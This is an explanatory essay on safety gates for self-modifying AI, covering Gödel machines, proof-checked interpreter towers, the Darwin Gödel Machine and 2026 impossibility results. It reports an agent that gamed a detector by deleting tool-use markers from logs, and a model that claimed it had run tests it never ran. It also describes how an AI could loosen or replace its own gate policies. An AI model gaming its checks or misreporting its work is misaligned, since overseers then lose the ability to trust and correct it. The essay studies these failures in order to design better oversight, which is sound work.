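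The machine needs no extra protection against harmful later rewrites, because the value of switching includes everything that happens afterwards, so a proof that the first rewrite is good already takes them into account. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all "meta-levels" into one. He also proves that every rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. His proof assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be sound, since a consistent theory can prove false claims about the future.

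A Gödel machine keeps its internal safeguards, including its proof searcher, only as long as doing so serves its utility function. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding policy is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

### Why the first rewrite is hard to justify

Suppose a Gödel machine's current program would earn 50 units over the machine's lifetime, and the machine finds a program that would earn 70. That improvement alone doesn't justify switching, because waiting might earn more. If the searcher would find a program worth 80 tomorrow, and the delay loses 1 unit, then waiting is worth 79. Before switching, the machine therefore has to prove that waiting is worth less than 70, which is a claim about all the programs and proofs it has not found yet.

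In some tasks this is easy. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could earn rewards by repeatedly pressing a lever but is busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose each press earns 1 unit, no action earns more, and 100 steps remain. Pressing the lever from now on earns 100 units. Waiting even one step earns at most 99, whatever the machine discovers later.

However, a contributor to the online discussion *AI reflection problem* points out that a machine that makes this rewrite never improves its proof searcher and instead jumps straight to the best strategy. In harder tasks, the best strategy may be one that no program can follow, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that a strategy is best. The contributor sees no convincing reason why the proof search should ever end in such cases.

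Löb's theorem causes a further difficulty. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time it takes. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good. The general reason to expect good rewrites is that whatever the machine proves is true, which is the reflection schema again. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine could get around the obstacle only by rewriting itself into machines with weaker theories. The problem does not arise in the lever example because the limit of 99 units holds even if all the machine's later proofs are wrong.

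Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove is an improvement. He thinks this should not worry us, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people, unlike the machine, can rely on their belief that its theory is sound.

The same contributor proposed a simpler design, in which a fixed program M searches for proofs and a separate program O acts. When M proves that another program would earn more than O, it replaces O and continues searching. M only has to compare the new program with O, not with any program it might find later, so an improvement from 50 to 70 is enough to replace O. Since M can also make O self-modifying, the contributor expected to keep most of the speed of a full Gödel machine. This design resembles guaranteed-safe AI. The contributor acknowledged a familiar weakness, which is that O might accidentally destroy the hardware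 M runs on.

### A tower of gates

Amin proposes something between a machine that can rewrite everything and a fixed program M. Her design has three parts:

- the *substrate*, which is the system that changes;
- the *gate*, which accepts or rejects each change;
- the *proposer*, which may be a person, a language model or a search program, and must supply whatever evidence the gate requires.

Her main example is a *reflective tower* of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, level 2 runs level 1, and so on. The idea comes from programming languages such as Black, in which a program can change the interpreter that is running it. These languages were powerful but very hard to reason about, because the meaning of a program could change while it was running.

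Amin places a gate at each boundary between levels. A change to the level 1 interpreter has to satisfy the policy of the gate between levels 0 and 1. That policy can change too, but only through the gate one level up.

The policy in her example is that every change must be a *conservative extension* of the system. Here this means that whenever the old interpreter produces a result, the new one produces the same result. The new interpreter may also produce results where the old one reported an error. (Logicians use the same term differently, for theories.)

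The interpreter uses the notation of the language Lisp, in which (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally causes an error, because 2 is a number and not a function. The proposed change gives it a meaning by treating the application of a number as multiplication. The new rule works as follows:

1. If the first item is a number, multiply it by the others.
2. Otherwise, use the old rule.

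Applying a number as a function never succeeded under the old rule, so the new rule cannot contradict it. The proposer turns this argument into a formal proof, which Lean's kernel checks. The gate then admits the change. Afterwards (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

Another proposal is a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. One of Amin's tests in *lean-emerald* runs it behind a gate that accepts everything. With the multiplication rule already in place, (2 3 4) gives 48 and (+ 1 2) gives 6. The old interpreter gave 3 for (+ 1 2), so the wrapper is not a conservative extension. No valid proof can show that it is, so the gate that requires a proof rejects it.

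While the system is running, the gate in *lean-emerald* only compares each proposal with a list of changes whose proofs Lean has already checked. The proofs take much more work. The project has about 3,600 lines of Lean, and the version it simplifies had about 19,000, even though the language they describe is tiny.

This policy protects successful results but not errors, and some safeguards depend on errors. Suppose a monitor at a waterworks opens the drain whenever the control program reports an error. After the change, a typing mistake that used to cause an error may produce the number 24 instead, in which case the drain would stay shut.

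The policy could be even more harmful if people applied it to a gate's own code. A conservative extension has to preserve any "no" the gate returns, but if the gate rejects a plan by stopping with an error, the extension may turn that rejection into an acceptance. The builders would therefore have to require the extension to preserve these rejections too.

### Where the tower ends

namin, in *lean-grey*, proves a safety theorem for a tower whose policies can change. It states that any program leaves the tower a conservative extension of what it was before, even if the program changes the interpreters and the policies. The theorem assumes that every policy in the tower, and every policy on the list of possible replacements, accepts only conservative extensions.

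This assumption is necessary. Under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a change that makes basic operations return 0. In one of the project's tests, the tower starts with a policy that rejects everything. A program replaces it with one that accepts everything, and can then install the multiplication rule. The test is meant only to show that policy changes take effect, but it also shows that a strict gate gives no protection if the AI can replace its policy with a lax one.

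Someone therefore has to establish that the policies are sound. According to namin, each level can check changes to the level below but not to itself. She expects that no program in the tower could verify the theorem's assumption for that tower, much as a theory cannot prove its own consistency, but she has not yet proved this. One can still prove particular policies sound from outside the tower, using Lean.

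For any gate that can change, we have to ask who can change it. If a higher gate approves the changes, the same question arises for the higher gate. Adding infinitely many higher gates does not help, because someone still has to choose the policy that each new level starts with.

A gate can approve changes to itself only if it checks them against a fixed standard. In Milawa, for example, every new checker had to be faithful to the original Level 1, no matter how many replacements came before it. If the gate checked each change against its current rule instead, one bad rule could let through all the bad rules after it. The chain of checks therefore has to end with something the AI cannot change or with a decision by people.

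Adding more gates can also make a system less safe. Suppose the lowest gate requires a proof for every action, but the gate above it lets the AI change the lowest gate's rules if the change passes a set of tests. The AI cannot prove that a tank with a limit of 100 cubic metres can safely hold 120, but it may find a rule change that raises the limit and passes the tests. Each gate should therefore be at least as hard to satisfy as the gates below it.

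The fixed part can be much stronger than the parts that change. In *climber*, another of Amin's projects, a language model proposes new axioms for a very simple logic and must supply a Lean proof that each one is true in all cases. One example is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The law holds if p is true. If p is false, p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false and the law holds again. The original logic cannot prove this law, but Lean can, so the gate accepts it.

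Lean can also prove that the original logic is sound. *climber* uses this proof to add the reflection schema for that logic, and the extended logic can then prove that the original one is consistent. This is possible because Lean was stronger than both logics from the start. The project takes only one such step but describes how to extend it to a longer series.

### Stricter, equivalent and looser changes

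How much authority a change needs depends on what the new gate would accept. Old(*x*) means that the old gate accepts proposal *x*, and New(*x*) means that the new gate accepts it. The table gives examples for the tank during its ten-hour drain repair, where *L* is the water level and *h* is the number of hours left.

| Kind of change | Example | Can the existing gate approve it by proof? |
|---|---|---|
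| Stricter | Lower the limit from 100 to 95 cubic metres | Yes, with a proof that New(*x*) implies Old(*x*) for every *x* |
| Equivalent | Run the same check with faster code | Yes, with a proof that New(*x*) and Old(*x*) always agree |
| Looser, with the same assumptions | Replace the rule *L* + 4*h* ≤ 100 with *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100 | Sometimes, with a proof that the new rule still guarantees safety in the world model |
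| Looser, with new assumptions | Add an axiom, narrow the world model or raise the limit | No |

The proofs that a change is stricter or equivalent only compare two programs, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle, as the proofs for a new checker in the same logic did. It can be hard to tell which kind of change a proposal is, so the gate can treat any change as looser unless the AI proves that it is stricter or equivalent. A change that tightens nine rules and loosens one also counts as looser.

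Changes that make the gate stricter also need some supervision, because they are easier to make than to undo. Once the gate has lowered the limit to 95, raising it back to 100 counts as loosening it. An AI could propose one restriction after another, each with a valid proof, until the gate rejects every plan. The fallback policy would keep the tank safe, but the system would be useless.

It would be worse if the AI restricted the rule for changing the gate, because the gate might then reject people's corrections to the world model. People therefore need a way to change the gate without its approval. They could also let the AI's restrictions expire after a week unless someone confirms them.

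The gate can approve some looser rules because their safety follows from a calculation. During the repair, for example, T can prove that the fallback policy will keep the tank safe whenever *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100. If the gate has been using the more cautious rule *L* + 4*h* ≤ 100, the AI can prove that the looser rule, *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100, is also safe. It could not prove the same of the rule "accept any action that T proves safe", because that proof would require the reflection schema.

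But the builders may have had a good reason for the more cautious rule. If the inflow turns out to be 6 cubic metres an hour instead of at most 5, only the old rule is still safe. The AI's proof is valid in the world model, but the change removes a margin that protected the tank from a mistake in that model. It would be sensible to let people decide about these changes too, at least where a failure would do serious harm.

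A change that loosens the gate and relies on new assumptions always requires outside authority. T cannot prove that a stronger theory is consistent, and adopting a narrower world model requires evidence about the real tank. Raising the limit from 100 to 120 changes which effects the specification treats as acceptable, so people have to decide how much risk to accept, even if engineers can calculate how likely a flood would be.

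Comparing the old and new acceptance rules is also not enough if the AI can change the data those rules use. Suppose the gate checks a log of water levels, and the AI changes the program that writes the log. The old and new gates would make the same decision on any given log, but the same flood may now produce a different log. The comparison has to cover everything between the event and the gate's decision.

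### Gates that test instead of prove

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build a Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents appeared. The systems that followed mostly replaced proof with testing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven beneficial. For example, a new tool might help one language model and confuse another.

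Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays the same throughout, and only the program around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its earlier attempts and proposes a new feature.
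3. It adds the feature to its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The new agent can enter the archive without scoring higher than its parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep weaker agents because these sometimes lead to better ones later, and the best agent in one run had ancestors that scored worse than their parents. This makes the entry test much weaker than Schmidhuber's target theorem.

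After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that had played no part in the search. With it, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the final agent solved 59.5%. This is good evidence that the system had become better at programming and had not just adapted to one model.

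The Polyglot results also show why such scores need an independent check. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A search that selects for high scores will tend to favour agents that were lucky or happen to suit the test tasks. A gate that relies on tests therefore needs fresh tasks and a limit on the errors that build up over many approvals.

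A more serious problem is that these benchmarks measure programming ability, not safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties that people care about, the process could worsen misalignment with each generation. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, but in one experiment an agent raised its score without doing the task.

In that experiment, the researchers wanted to stop the language model from inventing records of its own work. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a set of tests and that all had passed, although it had run none. To detect this, they had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a record of tool use.

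In a run of 150 rounds, one agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by removing from the log the markers it had been told to leave alone. The detector then had nothing to find, but the model could still invent records.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough because the check relied on markers from a program that the agents could edit, so part of the check was inside the system being checked.

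The change could also have looked like routine maintenance, since a comment in the new code described it as a switch to a "structured format". A reviewer who looked only at the comment and the higher score would probably have approved it. The episode is not evidence that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### Who approves changes to the checks

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nobody has to approve a change before the system tests it. The researchers instead ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored changes to the agents' code, and kept a complete history of them so they could restore an earlier version. These are reasonable precautions for an experiment, but a record of changes helps less once an agent has acted on the outside world.

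The agents could not modify the process that maintains the archive and chooses which of them to develop further. Zhang and colleagues give a limited computing budget, not safety, as the reason for this restriction, and they suggest letting that process evolve too in future work. They also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. Researchers could follow both suggestions if the part that evaluates and halts the agents stayed separate from the part that chooses among them. The paper leaves open how people should be involved in approving changes as such systems become more capable.

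*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure that applies to a whole *clade*, meaning an agent together with its descendants. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's requirement that a rewrite be good for all later rewrites, although it is an estimate rather than a proof. Using it also makes a faulty test more harmful, because the search would favour agents whose descendants are good at exploiting the fault.

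Developers who let an AI edit evaluation or monitoring code can use the distinction between stricter and looser changes even without formal proofs. They can run the old and new versions on stored cases and send the change to a person for review if the new version passes anything the old one flagged. This test won't catch a looser rule if no stored case reveals the difference. It also wouldn't have caught the missing markers, because the agent changed how the system wrote new logs, and the detector would still have read the old ones the same way.

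To catch changes like that, developers can plant a known failure in a new run, such as a made-up record of tool use, and check whether the detector still reports it. The AI that wrote the change should not choose the planted failures or the stored cases, because it could pick ones the new version handles correctly.

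## Impossibility results for verifying self-modifying AI

Four preprints from 2026 contain theorems that seem to rule out a reliable gate for an AI that modifies itself. Two build on Rice's theorem (1953), and the other two use statistics.

### Rice's theorem and the freedom to refuse

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

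"Never lets the tank overflow" is such a property. Suppose a checker could decide it for every control program. For any program M, we can write a controller that runs M in the background and keeps the tank from overflowing, but shuts the drain for good if M ever finishes. This controller has the property if and only if M runs forever, so the checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem.

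A gate has an easier task because it may refuse to approve a safe controller. If M only repeats one instruction, T easily proves that M never finishes, and the gate accepts the controller. If M searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, nobody knows whether it will finish, because Goldbach's conjecture is unresolved. The gate then rejects the controller, even though it may be safe.

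A gate is *sound* if it accepts nothing unsafe and *complete* if it accepts everything safe. Rice's theorem implies that a gate that always reaches a decision cannot be both, and a gate that checks proofs is not complete.

### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves. A fixed rule R turns each program *x* into its next version, R(*x*). If two programs compute the same function, their next versions must do so too. The theorem is about the set of programs for which

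*x* has the safety property P if and only if R(*x*) has it.

It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks P, that this program's next version also lacks P, and that R turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide which programs are in the set. This follows from Rice's theorem, because membership depends only on what a program computes, and the set includes the silent program, which lacks P before and after the rewrite, but excludes the safe program that becomes unsafe. The new part is applying the theorem to the property of keeping P instead of having P.

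Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will stay safe after its next rewrite, does not follow. In the preprint's example, P means "gives an output for every input", and R produces programs that give an output for no input other than 0. No such program has P, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will not stay safe" is always right.

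The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose P means "outputs 1 on input 0", and the next version treats input 0 as the old one treated input 1. The next version then has P only if the old one outputs 1 on input 1. Even when we know that the old program has P, no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The preprint also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But a controller could choose a new level each week at which to open the drain, always between 70 and 90 cubic metres. One proof could cover every version of this controller, even if its behaviour never settled.

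Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers does not avoid the problem, citing a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A verifier could check one fixed, finite system exhaustively, but this might take far too long. Despite these limits, a gate can still accept statements that have short proofs.

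The preprint includes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety, among the methods of containment. With this method, the AI must wait while the verifier checks each rewrite, and it must give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. These are real drawbacks of a gate, but a gate that has them can still be sound.

### Supervisors for supervisors

A second theorem in the preprint concerns a tower of AI systems, each supervising the one below. It assumes that every supervisor can run any computation and modifies itself by a rule like R. The first theorem then applies to each supervisor, so adding another on top only moves the uncertified part up a level.

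The impossibility result depends on the assumption that every supervisor modifies itself, which a fixed proof checker does not do. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor simpler than the AI it checks can inspect only a limited part of the AI's behaviour. This is true of a supervisor that watches outputs, but a proof checker reads a proof instead, and even a simple checker can verify a proof about a program that runs forever. People still have to trust the final supervisor, but it need not be another AI that keeps changing.

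The theorem is more relevant to proposals such as AI debate, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. If these assisting systems keep learning, a certificate for one version may not cover later versions.

A third theorem is about verifiers that approve a program if its outputs are correct on a finite list of inputs. Anyone who knows the list can write a program that is right on those inputs and wrong on all others. If the list grows, the program's next version can be right on the added inputs and still wrong on the rest, so the system passes every test and is never safe. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to proofs, which can cover every input at once.

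### A program that consults the gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* is about recognising improvements. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let *p* be a program that scores 0. Suppose a gate always reaches a decision and accepts a replacement for *p* exactly when it scores higher. Programs can use their own source code, so someone can write a program *q* that works as follows:

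1. Run the gate to find out whether it would accept *q* as a replacement for *p*.
2. If it would, output 0. If it would not, output 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* is not an improvement, and if it rejects *q*, then *q* is an improvement. Such a gate therefore cannot exist.

The preprint acknowledges that this comes close to restating Rice's theorem, but for any given gate, its proof also constructs a program that defeats it. This does little harm to a sound gate. Suppose the gate spends an hour looking for a proof that *q* is an improvement. It cannot find one, because *q* would then output 0 and that proof would be wrong. So the gate rejects *q*, and *q* outputs 1. A proof that *q* is an improvement exists, since a record of the calculation is enough, but the gate could not have found it within the hour.

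Further results go beyond Rice's theorem:

- *Searching is no easier than judging.* Suppose the gate only has to find one improvement among the proposals of a known program, if there is one. That program can offer copies of *p* and a single alternative that outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if it does not.
- *Randomness does not help.* Suppose a gate flips coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time in every case. An ordinary program could try every sequence of flips, calculate how often the gate accepts, and go with the majority.
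- *Limits do help.* If only outputs within a fixed number of steps count, and there are finitely many proposals, the gate can run them all. The trick with *q* then fails, because *q* would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit allows.

Lean proofs of the three main theorems accompany the preprint. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults people.

Time limits on testing create a different problem, even without self-reference or an adversary. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but wrong on another. The gate is right to accept each update by its own measure, because the measured score rises by 1, but the true score falls by 1. After five updates, both scores are 5.

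This can also happen to a gate that checks proofs. If the specification covers only the first hour, a valid proof guarantees nothing about the second. The preprint suggests repeating the evaluation periodically with a larger limit. A gate that checks proofs can also require the tank to be safe at every moment, which a single proof can establish.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what a statistical gate can achieve over an unlimited series of updates. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

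Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition limits the total risk. For example, an error rate of 0.01 at every step sums to infinity, but rates of 0.01/*n*² sum to about 0.016. The second condition requires useful acceptances to continue without limit. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second.

The main theorem concerns classifiers, which judge a proposal by some set of measured features. It has three assumptions:

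1. The safe and unsafe cases overlap, in the sense that any range of feature values that safe proposals can have, unsafe ones can have too.
2. No range of values favours safe proposals too strongly. Technically, a quantity called the Rényi divergence must be finite for some order above *p*/(*p* − 1), with *p* as in the next assumption.
3. The error rates fall at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.

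The sum of the TPRₙ is then finite, so the classifier fails the second condition. The proof uses a standard inequality,

TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β,

where β is between 0 and 1. If δₙ is 1/*n*² and β is 2/3, for example, TPRₙ is at most C/*n*^(4/3), and these numbers have a finite sum. As the gate becomes stricter, it rejects almost all the safe proposals along with the unsafe ones.

The theorem does not cover every way of keeping the total risk finite. Scrivens concedes that if δₙ falls more slowly, for instance as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), the best classifier may satisfy both conditions.

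The preprint calculates how well the best classifier can do for a fixed number of proposals. Suppose the feature values of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A classifier with error rate δ can accept at most a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1) of the safe proposals, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. With 100 proposals and a total risk of 1, δ is 0.01 and the classifier can accept about 9% of the safe ones. With a million proposals and the same total risk, its acceptance rates sum to about 87, compared with 500,000 for a sound gate that accepts half of all safe proposals.

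Any particular change to a network is either safe or unsafe, so the two kinds overlap only when the features have the same values for a safe change and an unsafe one. The theorem does not cover a classifier that takes every parameter as input, although such a classifier may still be unable to learn where the boundary lies.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen classifiers on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Random changes to the parameters left the network safe about 19% of the time. Every classifier failed. One that Scrivens retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42. Another classified all its training examples correctly, but its error rates added up to more than 50.

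These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they hardly test the theorem. No finite experiment can show that an infinite sum diverges. The standard classifiers also had roughly constant error rates, which would make the first sum infinite even if the theorem were false. A closer test would have made the classifiers stricter at the rates the theorem assumes.

### Staying close to a safe point

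Scrivens's alternative is to accept only parameters close to a setting known to be safe. Suppose that at that setting the robot stays at least a distance *m* from the obstacles in every test scenario, and that changing the parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most L·*d*. Any change smaller than *m*/L then leaves the robot clear of the obstacles. In one test, *m* was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.57, so the gate accepted changes smaller than about 0.0073.

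The method escapes the theorem because the overlap assumption fails. If L is correct, there are safe settings within that distance and no unsafe ones. A classifier that used distance from the safe setting as a feature could also escape the theorem. The escape depends on having a region that is provably free of unsafe cases. A gate that checks proofs has such a region too, since no unsafe proposal can have a valid proof if T is sound and the world model is correct. But if the world model has a constant chance of error at each step, the first sum is infinite again.

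The guarantee covers only the listed scenarios, and the region is very small. Scrivens reports that the distance check accepted no random changes of the size the classifiers had faced. It accepted all 500 changes that were about 30 times smaller, and all were safe, but a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well on those. The proven distance also shrinks as networks grow, from 0.0021 for a network with 240 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

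The second sum also counts accepted changes regardless of how much they improve the system. A gate could satisfy the condition by accepting tiny changes within the same region forever. In the robot test, the best improvement within the region was about 3%. To go further, the system has to verify a new safe setting and measure distances from there. Ten rounds of this gave an improvement of about 10%, but in the run reported in detail, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050.

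For large language models, the method depends on estimates. Scrivens tested it on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by changing 147,456 added parameters. Scrivens counted the model as safe if its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after training. This criterion has little to do with whether the model's text is harmful.

The estimated L would have allowed a distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. All 50 random changes within that distance were safe, as were 92 of 100 beyond it. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% for random changes, and an AI looking for an unsafe change would not choose at random.

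Other tests with estimated constants went less well. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of training. Testing with 10 adversarial prompts revealed no problems, but with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of the 49 checks made between regions and was still unsafe by that standard at the end. The tests on small controllers with a proven L are therefore much better evidence for the method than the tests on language models.

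### The price of sound refusal

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a gate based on any sound theory misses infinitely many true improvements. A computer can list every improvement that the theory proves by generating all its proofs. But no computer can list every true improvement, because this would require recognising every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of proven ones would complete it, which is impossible. A stronger sound theory may recover some of the missed improvements, but it would still miss infinitely many.

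This does not mean that the gate loses infinitely many useful kinds of behaviour, because it can refuse one program and accept another that does the same thing. Suppose the AI cannot prove that its controller is safe during the ten-hour repair. It can submit the same controller with a filter that runs the pump at full power whenever a command would break the rule *L* + 3*h* ≤ 100 or arrives too late. T can prove the filtered controller safe without proving anything about the original. If the original would always have obeyed the rule and answered in time, the two behave identically.

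The filter works because a computer can check each command as it arrives. No such check can confirm that one program is better than another over its whole lifetime. A filter also doesn't help with plans that depend on the AI's later skill. The safe and useful proposals that a sound gate refuses are therefore likely to be such plans or open-ended improvements. None of the four preprints measures how large this loss would be in practice. To find out, developers would have to run a gate on real tasks and count how many of the refused proposals were safe and useful.
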